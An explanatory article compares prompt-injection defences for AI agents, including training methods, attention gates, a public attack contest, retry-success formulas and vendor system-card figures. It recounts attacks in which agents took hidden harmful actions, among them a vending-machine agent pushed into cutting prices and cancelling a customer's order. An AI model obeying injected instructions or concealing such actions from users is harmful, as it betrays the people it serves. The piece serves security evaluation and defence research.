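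StruQ and Meta-SecAlign both trained on attacks prepared in advance. Earlier defences for image classifiers did too, and failed in the same way. Training that kept generating new attacks against the model made those classifiers more robust. GPT-Red and SecPO follow that approach, so these results are evidence against training on fixed examples more than against training in general. The team also did not test a system like CaMeL, whose limits on an agent's actions still apply when a model obeys an injection.

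### A public competition

Leading commercial models have faced adaptive attackers too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in simulated tasks such as sorting email or fixing a program. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

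Participants made 271,588 attack attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard science test, but attacks against it succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

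These rates are per attempt, whereas a figure like the 96 per cent for Meta-SecAlign is the share of goals that an attacker eventually achieved. The two can differ widely for the same model. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5 per cent of attempts worked, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The contest made attacks easier than usual in some ways. Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any separate filters. But each attack had only one turn to work, so a persistent attacker who could respond to the agent might do better.

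The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected mainly from weak ones can therefore make it look safer than it is.

Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of this contest, and it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, first practising on a simulation. It got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

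### When attackers can try again

For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$P(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

At Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5 per cent, this gives the attacker a 7.2 per cent chance of at least one success after 15 attempts and a 39.4 per cent chance after 100. The chance passes 50 per cent after 139 attempts, compared with eight at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent.

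The formula is too simple, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. With the same chance everywhere, the formula predicts that participants would have beaten it in about 80 per cent of scenarios, but they managed 35 per cent. Part of the gap may also come from participants concentrating on a few scenarios. If p_s is the chance in scenario s, and there are S scenarios, a better formula is

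$$P(k)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[1-(1-p_s)^k\big]$$

Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but after 200 attempts the attacker has succeeded in 43 per cent of scenarios, instead of the 63 per cent expected if every scenario had a 0.5 per cent chance. The share can never rise above half. A company therefore needs to know which of its own uses are weak, as well as the average.

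In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the chance without those safeguards would have reached 78.6 per cent by the eighth. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

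### The newest models

Companies' own reports show large improvements since the competition. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attackers, up from 96.23 per cent. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, a factor of about 18. OpenAI also used this kind of attacker to train the model, so the test favours it.

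Gray Swan tested the model separately on 1,810 attacks from its contests. OpenAI gives an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the competition was also 8.5 per cent, but for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, the new model's rate would be about 0.6 per cent per attempt. But the contests were held by April, months before the model's release, so nobody had revised the attacks against it.

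Related models can differ a lot. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections but failed to resist 2.87 per cent of indirect ones. If the tests are comparable, that indirect failure rate is almost 14 times that of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026.

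Claude has also improved, though less evenly. The firm Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive attackers given 200 attempts per coding scenario succeeded 0.41 per cent of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, Fable 5's counterpart with different safeguards, had the best result yet on an external injection benchmark by Gray Swan. But Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on coding and computer-use safety tests.

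Outside researchers at Simula were more critical. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 can be better than Opus 4.8 and still worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, along with its *System Card* (2026).

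When the competition's organisers reran the successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5 per cent on Claude Opus 4.5. Neither Gemini model is Google's latest.

The companies use different attackers, tasks and safeguards, so readers cannot tell from their figures which of the newest models is safest. Outsiders also cannot use the figures to separate the effects of training and architecture, because they don't know everything that changed between one model and the next.

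### Training and architecture on the same models

Shilov and colleagues compared their attention gates with SecAlign more directly, using open models and the same training data for both. They used reinforcement learning to train attacking models against different versions of each target, then tested the attackers on 100 new goals from InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools. The table shows the success rate of the strongest attacker in each case.

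| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

InjecAgent's fixed attacks all failed against GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

The gates also did better than a recent commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, against which the strongest attacker succeeded 36 per cent of the time. But a better attacker might get past the gates more often than the 10 per cent recorded. That figure came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. The attacker trained against the gates themselves reached only 3 per cent, but it had few successes to learn from, since 3.2 per cent of its training attempts succeeded, compared with 80.2 per cent for the one trained against SecAlign.

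The gates offered less protection against an attacker with full access to the model's weights. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds improving an attack designed to beat the gates. To succeed in half the cases on AgentDojo, this attack needed about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations per case against the gates and about 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> against either the undefended model or SecAlign. On InjecAgent, it needed a little over three times as many operations against the gates as against the other two. A single modern graphics processor can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so even the attack on the gates would take only minutes per case.

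The gates' developers ran this comparison, and some of them, including Evgenii Kortukov, had also built ASIDE. They had the expertise to set up ASIDE properly, but a stake in showing that their newer method was better. Other teams' results, including the 96 per cent that Nasr and colleagues measured, support the finding that SecAlign is weak against adaptive attacks, whereas the low rates for the gates come from their own developers.

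### What the defences cost

Making a model more secure can make it worse at ordinary tasks. This table compares three versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The last two rows give results on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge in which the prompt includes worked examples before the question.

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks that succeeded | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
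| AgentDojo, tasks completed under attack | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without an attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |
| GSM8K mathematics, one example | 93.7% | 2.0% | 93.2% |
| MMLU general knowledge, five examples | 82.8% | 28.4% | 82.4% |

SecAlign did far worse than the original model on the last two tests, even though the researchers had marked the entire prompt as trusted. It did about as well as the original when the prompt contained no examples. The transcripts show that it often answered one of the examples instead of the final question.

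Something similar happened in conversations. Shilov and colleagues gave the models three separate tasks in a row, one of which came with a block of untrusted data. The undefended model completed between 97 and 100 per cent of the tasks at every step, and the gated model came close. When the task with data came second, SecAlign completed it only 43 per cent of the time. In one conversation, the first question was about Thai food. The next task's data block named chocolate chip cookies, but SecAlign wrote a recipe for pad thai. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model went back to the recipe.

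SecAlign was trained on single exchanges with one instruction at the top, and seems to have learned to follow the first instruction it finds. The gates were trained on the same examples but did not learn to do this. More varied examples might again help, and OpenAI's experience suggests such losses are avoidable. Wallace and colleagues report that training against GPT-Red did not affect their model's normal capabilities, including on tests for needless refusals.

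With ASIDE, GPT-OSS-20B instead almost stopped producing usable tool calls. It completed 10 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks and close to none on three other agent benchmarks. The team had tried several ways of adapting ASIDE and kept the one that worked best on the original ASIDE paper's tests, which used single requests and models with no earlier instruction training. GPT-OSS-20B had already learned to use tools, and retraining the whole network on rotated embeddings and simple text tasks may have erased that skill. The result rules out this version of ASIDE for agents, but it doesn't show that rotation and tool use are incompatible.

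The gates' main loss was on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend on helpful outside instructions. SecAlign did better on AgentDyn and also completed more AgentDojo tasks than the gates, both with and without an attack. But on GPT-OSS-20B, the gates did better than SecAlign on AgentDojo and about as well on AgentDyn, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

### What a fair ranking would need

The comparison cannot show whether architecture is better than training, because SecAlign is no longer the strongest form of training. SecPO, which trains on much harder attacks, also resisted most adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, but it was tested with a different model and attacker. An independent test should use one base model and vary architecture and training separately.

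| Training examples | Ordinary network | Network with attention gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | SecAlign | The gates as published |
| Attacks that adapt during training | SecPO | The gates with SecPO's examples |

If the bottom left cell matched the bottom right, better training alone would be enough. If the gates still helped in the bottom row, the two approaches would be worth combining.

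The methods being compared should also train a similar number of parameters. On Llama 3.3 70B, SecAlign trains thousands of times as many parameters as the gates have, so the gates may have avoided SecAlign's unwanted behaviours simply because having fewer parameters limits what they can learn. LTBD would be a useful comparison because it also trains few parameters but does not change the attention calculation.

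People with no stake in the result should carry out the attacks, with full details of each defence and an equal budget for each. They should use both human experts and automated attackers. An automated attacker that rarely succeeds learns little, so each one should start from attacks that have already worked on other models. The results should show how success grows with the number of attempts and the computing power used.

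The test also needs more cases. With 100 goals, a measured rate of 10 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per cent. That is precise enough to tell the gates from SecAlign, but not to tell two strong defences apart.

Testers should run each defence at several strengths so that they can compare attack success rates between versions that complete the same amount of work. That work should include long conversations, prompts with examples, tool use and tasks that depend on outside instructions. Otherwise a defence could score well by ignoring text that the user needs.
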